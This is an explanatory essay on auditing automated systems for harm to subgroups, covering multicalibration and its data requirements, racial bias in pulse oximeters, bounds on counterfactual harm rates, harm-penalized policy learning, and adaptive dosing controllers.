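An auditor also can't simply consider every possible set of people, because any imperfect system does badly on the set of people it failed. Identifying that set afterward doesn't help predict whom the system will fail next. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to groups that a fairly simple rule can define from recorded traits.

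### Why no search is guaranteed to work

Kearns and colleagues state the audit problem for acceptance rates and false positive rates, but the same form works for any kind of failure. Let *P*(*g*) be the share of people in group *g*, *F*(*g*) the group's failure rate and *F* the overall failure rate. A system passes at threshold *τ* if every group in the chosen class satisfies

$$P(g)\,\left|F(g) - F\right| \le \tau$$

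If some group exceeds *τ*, the auditor must find a group that exceeds a slightly lower threshold, but not necessarily the worst group.

This search is a prediction problem. An auditor labels each person by whether the system failed them, then looks for a simple rule that predicts the label from their traits. If a group has an unusual failure rate, membership in it is such a rule, and any rule that predicts failures better than chance identifies a group with an unusual failure rate. In the race and gender example, guessing "rejected" for black women and "accepted" for everyone else would be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

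Computer scientists call the general problem weak agnostic learning. If some rule in a class predicts the labels noticeably better than chance, the learner must find one that does at least slightly better than chance. "Agnostic" means that no rule has to be perfect. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing and weak agnostic learning are equivalent, so a fast method for one gives a fast method for the other. Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple rules, such as "has traits A, B and C" or "a weighted sum of traits exceeds a threshold". So under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a badly served group in every dataset that contains one.

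This left open the possibility that the problem was hard only for unusual data or complicated groups. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that it remains hard in a much simpler setting, where the traits are independent and follow bell curves, and each group consists of everyone for whom some weighted sum of the traits is above zero. Every such group contains exactly half the population, so the difficulty doesn't come from the groups being rare.

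Even here, no fast algorithm can be guaranteed to find a group whose unfairness is within a reasonable factor of the worst group's. The proof assumes that learning with errors, a problem used to build encryption, is as hard as cryptographers believe. An earlier proof from 2024 covered groups with any threshold, and Huang and Juba's extends it to groups with the threshold fixed at zero.

These are worst-case results, and the hard datasets contain a pattern hidden like a message in code. Real patient data probably doesn't resemble them. But the results mean that a failed search can't prove that no harmed group exists. A successful search is much easier to verify, because once an auditor has named a group, anyone with new data can check its failure rate.

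### What auditors do instead

In practice, auditors use ordinary learning methods and accept that these may miss some groups. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to predict which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime. The classifier could use 122 features. The auditor used 18 of these, mostly about race, to search for groups of communities with an unusual rate of false alarms. Whenever it found a sufficiently unfair group, the researchers added a penalty for that group and refitted the classifier. Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds.

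The most accurate classifiers were wrong about 12% of the time and had an unfairness of 0.025. That could mean, for example, that a group's false alarm rate differed from the overall rate by 10 percentage points, if the group's low-crime members made up a quarter of all communities. Removing all the unfairness that the auditor could detect raised the error to 21%. Labeling every community low-crime would have given an error of about 30%.

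The experiment shows that a simple auditor can find groups worth correcting. It provides weaker evidence that no unfairness remained, because linear regression could have missed a group and the researchers trained and audited on the same records.

For categorical data, O'Neill and Costello instead test a classifier's predictions for every combination of traits against the range of true rates that the data support. A decision tree, a neural network and a tool designed to correct subgroup errors all made predictions that contradicted the evidence for many subgroups. Their own classifier declines to predict when neither answer fits the evidence. For example, if 50 of 100 people with identical records have a condition, predicting "yes" or "no" for all of them would misclassify half.

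The system was more accurate than the alternatives, but only on the subgroups for which it made a prediction. Someone still has to decide about the rest, so an audit should also count how often each group gets no prediction.

### Finding a group and correcting it

An audit is more useful if it also fixes the problems it finds. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for doing this in systems that predict probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within each of a large collection of groups, which may overlap.

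The algorithm starts by predicting 50% for everyone. It then looks for a group where, among people given the same prediction, the average outcome differs from that prediction by more than a tolerance *α*. It shifts those people's predictions by the difference and searches again, ignoring sets of people too small to measure. It stops when it finds no more differences that large.

Suppose the clinic tells every patient that their risk of a severe low is 10%. The true risk is 55% for atypical patients and 5% for everyone else, so the prediction is right on average. If a recorded trait identifies the atypical patients, the algorithm will find that their prediction is 45 points too low and raise it to 55%. The prediction for everyone else is then 5 points too high, so the algorithm lowers it to 5%.

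The loop must end because every correction makes the predictions more accurate. If a set makes up a share *s* of the population and its predictions are off by *δ* on average, correcting them reduces the mean squared distance from the true risks by *sδ*². In the example, the two corrections remove 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.02025 and 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.00225, which add up to the entire initial distance.

When predictions start at 50%, this distance is at most 0.25. If every group makes up at least a share *γ* of the population, the smallest sets that the algorithm corrects have a share of about *α*²*γ*. Each correction then removes at least about *α*²*γ* × *α*², so the number of corrections is at most on the order of

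$$\frac{1}{\alpha^4\gamma}$$

With a tolerance of 0.1 and groups that each make up at least 10% of the population, the bound is about 100,000 corrections, before constant factors. The bound doesn't depend on the number of groups, but finding the next group to correct can still take a very long time. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that learning a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as weak agnostic learning.

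The method does little harm to accuracy. For any existing predictor, there is a multicalibrated one whose mean squared distance from the true risks exceeds the original's by less than 6*α*. That guarantee means little unless *α* is below about 0.04, since predicting 50% for everyone already keeps the distance to at most 0.25. More usefully, a predictor that changes substantially when multicalibrated becomes more accurate. This is an advantage over methods that equalize error rates, which can make predictions worse.

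The loop corrects only the predictions, so atypical patients still have a 55% risk of a severe low until someone changes their dose. And if no recorded trait distinguishes them from other patients, the loop leaves everyone's predicted risk at 10%.

### How much data multicalibration needs

Several papers from 2026 settle how much data multicalibration requires. They add up a group's miscalibration at each predicted value, weighted by how many people in the whole population it affects, and define the error *ε* as the total for the worst group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the required data grows as 1/*ε*³ when the number of groups can grow as *ε* shrinks. For a fixed number of groups, the rate is 1/*ε*², the same as for ordinary calibration.

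The first methods to reach the 1/*ε*³ rate gave randomized predictions, so two patients with identical records could receive different risk scores. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) showed that a deterministic predictor, which always gives identical records the same score, can reach the same rate. The amount of data it needs depends on the number of groups only through a logarithm, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles one term.

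*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) studies a weaker standard, under which predictions must be calibrated for the whole population but need only be right on average within each group. The table compares how quickly the number of records required grows under each standard, for a moderately large collection of groups. The figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so a hospital can't use them to decide how many records to collect.

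| Standard | Growth rate | *ε* = 0.1 | *ε* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, whole population only | 1/*ε*² | 100 | 10,000 |
| Weaker group standard, randomized scores | 1/*ε*^2.5 | 316 | 100,000 |
| Weaker group standard, fixed scores | 1/*ε*^2.67 | 464 | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration, randomized or fixed scores | 1/*ε*³ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Multicalibration, original 2017 algorithm | 1/*ε*⁷ | 10 million | 100 trillion |

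The weaker standard can miss errors that cancel out within a group. If a score is 20 points too high for half of a group and 20 points too low for the other half, it is right on average even though it is wrong for every member.

The fastest methods examine every group in turn, which is impossible for a collection such as all groups defined by small decision trees. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives an algorithm that instead repeatedly uses a standard learning method to find the group that best fits a set of weights. The amount of data it needs grows as *d*/*ε*³, where *d* measures how complex the groups are and *ε* is the calibration error allowed.

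A regulator usually has to check a predictor that a company has already trained. In the same paper, Okoroafor proves that even approximating such a predictor's multicalibration error can be computationally intractable. For some collections of groups, training a good predictor is easier than measuring the error of an existing one.

A stricter measure, swap multicalibration, avoids this problem by letting the auditor choose a different worst group for each predicted value, which makes the calculation manageable. A predictor that passes the stricter test also passes the ordinary one. Regulators could therefore use the stricter test as the standard, though it takes more data to check and some acceptable predictors would fail it.

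### Rare groups

All of these error measures multiply a group's error by its size, so they allow very large errors in very small groups. Take a chatbot that fails 2% of its users, and suppose that for some rare group the failure rate is 20%. If the group is 0.15% of users, the share who show signs of suicidal planning by OpenAI's estimate, the overall rate is

$$0.0015 \times 20\% + 0.9985 \times 2\% = 2.03\%$$

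An increase from 2% to 2.03% is almost impossible to detect. In a random sample of 10,000 users, the overall rate has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, about five times the increase. The formal audit would also fail to flag the group at any reasonable threshold, because the group's size times its excess failure rate is only 0.00027.

The random sample of 10,000 contains about 15 members of the group. About three of them experience a failure, as do about 200 other users. If the group's failure rate were 2%, three or more failures among 15 people would occur only 0.3% of the time, so an auditor who already suspected this group would have good evidence of a problem. But an auditor who searched 1,000 groups of this size would expect to find about three such results by chance. A group found by searching therefore needs confirmation on new data.

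Finding no failures is even less informative. If none of the 15 users experienced one, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a serious failure that affects 1% of the group, the number of members *n* needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case is given by

$$1 - 0.99^n \ge 0.95$$

The answer is about 300 people. A random sample would have to include 200,000 users to contain that many members of the group.

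Learning to predict well for a small group has a similar data requirement. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies methods that aim to do nearly as well for every group as the best available model for that group. In the general case, the amount of data needed to guarantee this grows with the inverse square of the smallest group's share, which for a share of 0.15% is a factor of about 444,000. If the algorithm can list every group a person belongs to, and nobody belongs to too many, the factor is about 667, which is the number of random users needed, on average, to find one member of the group.

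An auditor who can recruit members of the group directly, rather than sampling the whole population at random, needs 300 people instead of 200,000. The auditor can still estimate the overall failure rate by weighting each group's result by its share of the population.

If membership isn't recorded, a detector can narrow the search. Suppose it catches 90% of the group and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, like the earlier detector. To find 300 members, the auditor would run it on about 222,000 users and have people review the roughly 2,500 it flagged. The reviewers would judge each reply in light of the user's circumstances. This is feasible for a large company, though reading such conversations raises privacy concerns.

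The sample would still leave out the 10% of the group that the detector misses. If those are people who express distress indirectly or in another language, the chatbot might also serve them worst.

Targeted sampling works only for groups someone has thought of. A sensible audit would combine it with an automated search of the general data, then recruit more members of any group the search suggests may be harmed.

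### Pulse oximeters

Auditors can miss a badly served group for decades even when it is large and easy to name. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much light passes through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and studies reported larger errors in Black patients as early as 1990. Hospitals still relied on the devices for all patients, including those with COVID-19.

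*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, published by Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues in December 2020, compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken at nearly the same time. They counted how often a reading of 92% to 96%, which would usually reassure a doctor, was paired with a blood test showing a true oxygen level below 88%. At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients (88 of 749) and 3.6% of those from white patients (99 of 2,778). In a second dataset from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

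This is a multicalibration check on a single trait. The same reading meant different things for the two groups, and the pooled failure rate at Michigan, 5.3%, matched neither group's rate. The researchers used the race in patients' records, which is only a rough guide to skin tone, so the difference in failure rates between patients with the lightest and darkest skin could be larger than these figures suggest.

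The tests required before sale could easily miss the problem. Guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 2013 recommended testing an oximeter on at least ten healthy people, of whom at least two should have dark skin. For most devices, the error over all readings, measured as a root mean square, had to be no more than 3 percentage points. If the error was 2 points for eight volunteers with light skin and 5 points for two with dark skin, the pooled figure would be

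$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 2^2 + 0.2 \times 5^2} \approx 2.9$$

and the device would pass.

Regulators responded slowly. The FDA warned of the problem in February 2021 and held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024. In 2024, an independent review for the UK government recommended that regulators require evidence of accuracy on darker skin before approving new devices. In January 2025, the FDA proposed draft guidance under which manufacturers would test at least 150 people, at least a quarter of them in each of three ranges of skin tone, and check whether accuracy differed with skin tone. This targeted sampling would put at least 38 people with dark skin in each study instead of two. But the draft came four years after the 2020 study and did nothing to correct the devices already in use.

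### When the system acts over time

An insulin controller is harder to audit than an oximeter because it sets the patient's dose instead of only taking a measurement. Suppose an audit finds that one group spends far more time than others with low glucose. To tell whether the controller is at fault or these patients' glucose is hard to control, the auditor must estimate what would have happened under doses that the controller didn't give.

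If the controller sometimes varies its doses at random, the auditor can reweight the records. Let *μ* be the policy that produced them and *π* an alternative. For patient *i*, let *h* be the history before each decision, *a* the dose given and *R* the total result. The standard estimate of how well the alternative would have done is

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}\right) R_i$$

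The audit gives more weight to records in which the controller happened to act as the alternative would have, and less to the rest. If the clinic gave everyone exactly 9.4 units, this reweighting can't show what 4 units would have done, because nobody received that dose.

Even when the controller's doses vary somewhat, few records match an alternative policy over a long sequence of decisions. Suppose the alternative always chooses one dose, and the controller chose that dose 99% of the time. The two policies then agree on all 288 of a day's decisions on only 5.5% of days. An auditor with one day of records from each of 300 members of a rare group would have about 17 usable days. For a full week of decisions, the chance of complete agreement is about two in a billion. Auditors can compare shorter periods, which requires assumptions about later effects, or use a simulator, which requires the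 simulated patients to be accurate.

The system also affects which outcomes anyone records. Doctors are less likely to order a blood test for a patient whose oximeter reading looks normal, so falsely normal readings, the most dangerous errors, may be the least likely to be checked. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to estimate multicalibration error when some outcomes are missing. In one version, the auditor needs a sample of confirmed cases, a sample of people whose outcomes are unknown, and the prevalence of the condition.

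The method corrects for the missing outcomes if the confirmed cases are a random sample of all cases. That assumption fails if the system being audited influences who gets tested. An auditor could avoid the problem by testing a random sample of patients, whatever their readings.

People who leave a system also disappear from its data. In the earlier example of a clinic losing patients, the share of atypical patients fell from 10% to 1.4% in a month. An auditor who wanted 300 atypical patients would need a random sample of 3,000 before that month and more than 21,000 after it. Auditors should therefore also follow up with people who have stopped using the system.

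Acting on an audit changes the data again. When the clinic learns that atypical patients have a 55% risk of a severe low, doctors will presumably reduce those patients' doses. If the risk then falls to 5%, the corrected prediction is 50 percentage points too high. Someone who retrained the controller on the new records without including the dose reductions might conclude that these patients were safe on the original dose.

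## Can a system be required to leave no one worse off?

A policy can improve the average result for every group an auditor checks and still make some members of each group worse off. Developers can try to prevent this by limiting the harm rate, the share of people who do worse than they would under a stated baseline.

A patient's potential outcomes are *Y*(1) with a treatment and *Y*(0) under the baseline, where higher values are better. The treatment harms the patient if *Y*(1) is lower than *Y*(0). In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) proposed an early formal definition of this kind for automated decisions. When they applied it to choosing drug doses, they found doses that were just as effective as those chosen by the usual method and much less harmful.

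Li and colleagues give an example with four patients who each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. The patients look alike, so the policy must treat them all the same way. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 18 + 12 = 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication lowers the total to 18 + 11 = 29 and cuts the harm rate from a half to a quarter. The patients who would have gained from a second operation lose more in total from this change than the others gain, but the harm rate doesn't count their loss because medication is the baseline.

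### Why a trial can't count the people harmed

In a randomized trial, each person receives only one of the two options. The trial can show how common each outcome is under each option, but *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that it can't show what outcome a given person would have had under the other option.

Suppose 60% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% recover without it. Both populations in this table would produce that result:

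| Patients who would recover | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| With or without treatment | 50% | 10% |
| Only with treatment | 10% | 50% |
| Only without treatment (harmed) | 0% | 40% |
| Under neither option | 40% | 0% |

The harm rate can't exceed 40%, because harmed patients don't recover with the treatment and only 40% of patients fail to. If *p*₁ is the recovery rate with treatment and *p*₀ the rate without it, the general limits are

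$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; \text{harm rate} \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1)$$

Enrolling more patients would make the two recovery rates more precise but would not narrow this range.

Counting harmed patients in a simulator doesn't settle the question, because the count depends on how the simulator links a patient's outcomes under the two treatments, which real data can't confirm. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (2026) shows that models of patients can make the same predictions for each treatment and still imply different harm rates. According to the paper, the upper limit on the harm rate is only the worst possibility consistent with the data, not evidence that so much harm occurs.

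### Narrowing the range

Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that the tightest possible limits using recorded traits come from applying the formula separately to each group of people with the same traits and then averaging the results.

Suppose half of the patients carry a genetic marker. Of the carriers, 50% recover with the treatment and 90% without it, so the treatment harms between 40% and 50% of them. Of the non-carriers, 70% recover with it and 10% without it, so it harms at most 10% of them. The overall recovery rates are still 60% with the treatment and 50% without it, but the harm rate must now be between 20% and 30%. The clinic could treat only non-carriers, which would raise the recovery rate to 80% and reduce the harm rate to at most 5%.

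Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on job counseling, where the outcome was finding work within six months. Moving everyone from a private counseling program to a public one would slightly raise the average employment rate. When the analysis ignored people's traits, the data were consistent with the change harming no one. Including traits raised the lower limit on the share harmed above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would have found work in that time only under the private program. The method can't identify those people, but it can point to groups in which the average effect is negative.

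Stronger assumptions can reduce the range to a single number. *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (Shahn and Madigan, 2025) describes an approach by Wu and Mao that combines several studies. Suppose a second hospital has healthier patients, of whom 80% recover untreated and 72% recover with treatment. Assume also that treatment works equally well at both hospitals for patients who would recover untreated, and likewise for those who would not. The recovery rates at the two hospitals then give two equations with two unknowns, and solving them shows that treatment preserves recovery for 80% of patients who would recover untreated and produces it for 40% of those who would not. At the original hospital, where half of patients would recover untreated, the treatment therefore harms 20% of that half, or 10% of all patients. However, data from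 two hospitals are not enough to test the assumption that treatment works equally well at both for each group.

### Penalizing harm during training

Li and colleagues assume that a patient's outcomes under two actions follow a joint normal distribution with a known correlation *ρ*. The correlation describes whether patients who would do unusually well under one action would also do unusually well under the other. For a patient in state *x*, the harm rate of action *a* compared with baseline action *b* is then

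$$\text{HR}(x; a, b) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_b - r_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}}\right)$$

where *r* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under each action, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Data can supply everything in this formula except *ρ*.

Suppose surgery is 1 point better than medication on average, and outcomes under each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The harm rate is 36% if the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments is 0, 31% if it is 0.5, 13% if it is 0.9 and zero if it is 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no data can determine the correlation, and recommend trying a range of values.

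Their method has two stages. The first estimates the harm rate for every recorded decision and subtracts a penalty from the recorded outcome:

$$\hat{R} = Y - \beta\,\text{HR}(x; a, b)$$

In the four-patient example, the second operation is better than medication by an average of a quarter of a point per patient, but it harms half the patients. A penalty *β* above 0.5 would therefore make medication the better choice.

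The second stage is fitted Q-iteration, a standard way to learn a policy from old records. It estimates *Q*(*x*, *a*), the long-run total that follows from taking action *a* in state *x*. In each round, it fits a new estimate to the targets

$$\hat{R} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(x', a')$$

where *x*′ is the patient's next state and *γ*, which is below 1, gives later results less weight. The final policy chooses the action with the highest *Q*.

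Li and colleagues prove that the policy's penalized score approaches the best possible score with better harm estimates, more data and more rounds. Its harm rate also approaches that of the best penalized policy, faster if close decisions are rare. But the best penalized policy may itself harm many people if *β* is small. The proof also requires accurate harm estimates, which more data won't provide if *ρ* is wrong.

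### What the penalty achieved

The table shows results from the simpler of two simulations. "Average harm" here measures the size of the losses rather than how many people suffer them.

| Policy | Outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| Penalty of 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| Penalty of 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |
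| Random actions | 1.548 | 0.134 |

A small penalty nearly halved the harm with little downside. Raising the penalty above 0.5 did not reduce harm further, and at 0.9 the outcome was worse than with random actions.

This simulation does not test whether the method protects hidden atypical patients. The treatment's immediate effect is −0.6 times the patient's state, so it harms exactly the patients whose state is above zero, and a policy that observes the state can identify them all. Ordinary training can still favor treating some of them, because treatment raises their next state and so improves their later outcomes. The method counts harm at each step separately, so it penalizes a short-term loss even when the same patient gains more later.

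Li and colleagues also used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each followed for 60 months. They grouped the drug combinations into four actions and used one as the baseline. Ordinary training gave an estimated outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 26.8%. The penalized policies had lower harm rates, from 6.5% to 13.0%, but their estimated outcomes were also 6% to 19% lower, at 4.901 to 5.701. A 19% loss is substantial, though the paper calls these outcomes comparable.

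The ordinary policy has the same reported harm rate under all three assumed correlations, although the formula for that rate depends on the correlation. The researchers therefore seem to have varied the correlation when training the policies but not when measuring their harm. If so, the results don't show how uncertain the harm rates are.

### A cap that doesn't require a known correlation

In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) avoid choosing a correlation by planning for the worst case. Their method applies to outcomes that are either good or bad. Treatment can't have harmed a treated person whose outcome was good, and it couldn't have harmed an untreated person whose outcome was bad without it. The method counts everyone else as possibly harmed. For each kind of person, it uses whichever arm of the trial is expected to give fewer possible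 harms, then sets a cutoff for whom to treat.

A system can use data from a randomized trial to enforce a chosen limit on the probability that a new person from the same population is both treated and harmed. The limit holds even if the models used to predict outcomes are inaccurate.

They tested the method on data from an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory, while a control group had a neutral conversation with the chatbot. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 out of 100 after the conversation. The test data covered 667 people.

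| Policy | People treated | Good outcomes | Estimated harm, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 27.4% | 3.9% |
| Limit harm to 2.5% | 605 | 25.4% | 2.5% |

The limit preserved almost nine-tenths of the benefit. The harm estimates have standard errors of about 1 percentage point, so the reduction in harm is uncertain. Like a cap on average danger, the guarantee covers only the population as a whole, so it could permit harm to every member of a small group.

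### Separate safety thresholds in a Medicaid program

Setting a limit for each group would address that weakness. Basu, Patel and colleagues tried this in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (2025), using records from a program for patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. The program's staff choose among nine actions, such as a phone call, a home visit or no contact.

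The researchers first trained a model to predict the risk of adverse events from a patient's situation. They then set a risk threshold for each group and labeled situations below it "safe". In one version, they chose thresholds to label the same share of situations safe in every group. In the other, they labeled as many situations safe as possible while keeping the adverse event rate among them within 2 percentage points of the rate under a single threshold for everyone. Finally, they trained a policy to imitate what staff had done in the safe situations.

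When the goal was equal shares, 87.5% to 88.1% of situations counted as safe in each racial group, and adverse events followed 1.1% to 1.2% of those situations. When the goal was to cap adverse events, 99.6% to 99.7% counted as safe, and the event rate was 1.6% to 1.8%. The cap excluded almost no situations because its tolerance of 2 percentage points was larger than the event rate.

The policies performed about equally well overall. On a scale where adverse events count as negative, the new method scored −0.157, with a 95% interval from −0.171 to −0.144. A simpler method that imitated staff while giving groups different weights scored −0.158. The two methods' estimates were also nearly identical within each racial group. Groups with fewer than 200 records used the common threshold instead of their own.

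This study defines harm as an adverse event, whether or not a different action would have prevented it. A patient who would have gone to the hospital anyway counts as harmed, but a patient made worse off by a badly timed visit does not, unless they also have an adverse event. The study therefore shows how to equalize access and predicted risk across groups, but not how to prevent a policy from making individuals worse off.

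### Causing harm and failing to help

A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient who would have lived than to fail to save one who would have died. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) represents this view by weighting harm more heavily than help.

In the trial where recovery rises from 50% to 60%, let *h* be the harm rate. The treatment must help 10% + *h* of patients. If each harmed patient counts twice as much as each helped one, the net benefit is

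$$(10\% + h) - 2h = 10\% - h$$

The treatment is worthwhile if *h* is below 10%, but *h* could be anything from 0 to 40%.

Ben-Michael and colleagues respond by choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to some alternative. If the alternative is never treating, the clinic shouldn't start treatment, because starting could mean a loss of up to 30 points. But if treating everyone is the alternative, the clinic shouldn't stop, because stopping could mean a loss of up to 10 points. The recommendation changes with the alternative, even though the data and the weights stay the same.

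They applied the method to 5,735 intensive-care patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted through the heart to measure pressure in the lungs. The procedure raised the death rate within 30 days by an estimated 4.5 percentage points, though it may save some patients. They considered simple rules that used two clinical measures to decide who should get the catheter, and counted a death caused by it twice as much as a death prevented. The resulting rule gave no one the catheter when the comparison was never using it, but still gave it to some patients when the comparison was an ideal policy. More generally, reducing the possible number of patients harmed by the catheter increased the possible number who would die without it but could have been saved.

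### The baseline decides whom the rule protects

In the dose example, suppose the clinic gives everyone 10 units. Any reduction harms the typical patients, so a strict no-harm rule would leave each atypical patient with a loss of 36. The same rule would block any change from a common dose between 4 and 10 units, because every change makes one type of patient worse off.

Allowing the clinic to harm up to 10% of patients does not solve this. This rule would still block the earlier cut from 10 units to 9.4, which harms 90% of patients but raises each one's loss by only 0.36. It would also permit a rise from 7 units to 10, which quadruples each atypical patient's loss from 9 to 36. A limit on the share of people harmed does not protect a group that fits within the limit, and it can prevent a clinic from helping that group when doing so would slightly harm everyone else.

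Measuring the size of the losses works better here. The total loss to the people harmed, divided by the number of patients, is 0.32 for the cut and 2.7 for the rise. A limit of 1 on this figure would permit the cut and block the rise.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give another reason not to rely on harm rates alone. In their hypothetical example, one-sixth of patients with latent tuberculosis die if untreated, and the rest stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with a highly drug-resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one-sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection. Strong antibiotics harm at most half of patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics harm at most half compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds compared with no treatment. A clinic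 that accepted any change that helped at least as many people as it harmed, and updated its baseline each time, could therefore end up with a treatment that harms most patients compared with its original baseline.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to score each outcome and choose the treatment with the best average score. This prevents circular rankings and avoids the need to know how the same patient would fare under different treatments. But Sawant and Stensrud also show that different scores can reverse the ranking. An average also lets one patient's gain offset another's loss, which a limit on harm was meant to prevent.

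The clinic could measure harm against a common dose of 7 units, which serves both types equally, instead of against current practice. Staying at 10 units would then count as harming the atypical patients. If the clinic could tell the types apart, it could give each patient the dose they need, and even a strict no-harm rule would allow this whatever the baseline.

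## Can a controller adapt to each person instead?

A controller that treats the same person many times can start from a compromise and move away from it as the person's responses reveal their hidden context.

### Working out who the patient is

Suppose the clinic in the dose example treats each patient daily. After every dose it gets a rough measurement *m* of how much the patient needed, with a standard error of 6 units. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the patient is atypical after *n* measurements are

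$$\frac{P(\text{atypical})}{P(\text{typical})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\,\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(m_i \mid \text{need is } 4)}{P(m_i \mid \text{need is } 10)}$$

The best next dose is 10 − 6*p*, where *p* is the current probability that the patient is atypical. The table follows an atypical patient whose measurements all happen to be 4.

| Measurements so far | Probability of being atypical | Next dose | Loss from that dose |
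|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.40 | 29.16 |
| 1 | 15% | 9.07 | 25.7 |
| 3 | 33% | 8.01 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 58% | 6.55 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 94% | 4.34 | 0.1 |

Over the first ten doses, this patient's total loss is 116, compared with 292 at a constant 9.4 units. If only 1% of the population were atypical, the probability that this patient is atypical would take about nine measurements to reach 50%, instead of between four and five. The controller therefore adapts more slowly to a rare type, but it still adapts if it allows for that type from the start. If the training population left that type out, its starting probability is zero, which no measurement can raise.

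Developers rarely write out these odds. They train a neural network on many simulated people and let it learn what to do after each history. *MATE* (2026) distinguishes policies that explicitly estimate the context from policies that just carry a memory, which training shapes only by rewarding good decisions. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the second kind is in use, the network's weights stay fixed and only its memory changes as it gains experience with one case.

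Training an adaptive controller usually still maximizes an average over people, so the controller may learn to adapt well to common types and poorly to rare ones. Greenberg and colleagues tested adaptive policies on simulated robots and found that extra training on hard tasks still raised returns on the worst 5% of tasks.

### When to pause a cancer drug

The prostate cancer study by Xie and colleagues compares a fixed rule with a policy based on each patient's history. The drug abiraterone suppresses sensitive cancer cells but not resistant ones. Under continuous treatment, the sensitive cells die off and the resistant cells then grow without competition. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug so that sensitive cells recover and compete with the resistant ones.

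The fixed rule, AT50, uses PSA, a blood marker of tumor size. It pauses the drug once PSA falls below half its pretreatment level and restarts it once PSA returns to the full pretreatment level. In a pilot trial, 17 men treated this way were off the drug 46% of the time, and their median time before the cancer progressed was more than twice that of a separate group treated continuously.

Xie and colleagues simulated tumors with a model fitted to the records of 32 men, the 17 from the trial and 15 treated continuously:

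$$\frac{dS}{d\tau} = r_S S\left(1 - \frac{S+R}{\kappa(1-0.95u)}\right) \qquad \frac{dR}{d\tau} = r_R R\left(1 - \frac{6S+R}{\kappa}\right)$$

*S* and *R* are the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, *r* is each type's growth rate, and *κ* is the largest number of cells the body can support. The drug is on when *u* = 1 and off when *u* = 0. The 6 means that one sensitive cell slows the growth of resistant cells as much as six resistant cells would.

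The researchers trained a network with memory on about a million virtual patients, who differed in their starting numbers of each cell type. Every 28 days, the network decided whether to give the drug. PSA shows the tumor's total size but not its mix of cell types, so the network had to infer the mix from how PSA rose and fell. The cancer counted as progressed once the tumor reached 120% of its original size, and simulations stopped after 65 months.

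In 1,000 new virtual patients, the mean time before progression was 15.8 months under continuous treatment, 29.6 under AT50 and 50.4 under the learned policy. AT50 and the learned policy used about the same amount of drug. Xie and colleagues counted a patient as harmed if the cancer progressed more than three months sooner than it would have under continuous treatment. By that measure, AT50 harmed 28.4% of patients even though it nearly doubled the mean time before progression, while the learned policy harmed 0.2%.

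AT50 harmed 39.9% of patients in the third with the smallest share of resistant cells, compared with 10.8% in the third with the largest. This is probably because the number of sensitive cells can grow by a factor of up to 1.8 between visits. A tumor just below the restart threshold at one visit can therefore pass 120% of its original size before the next.

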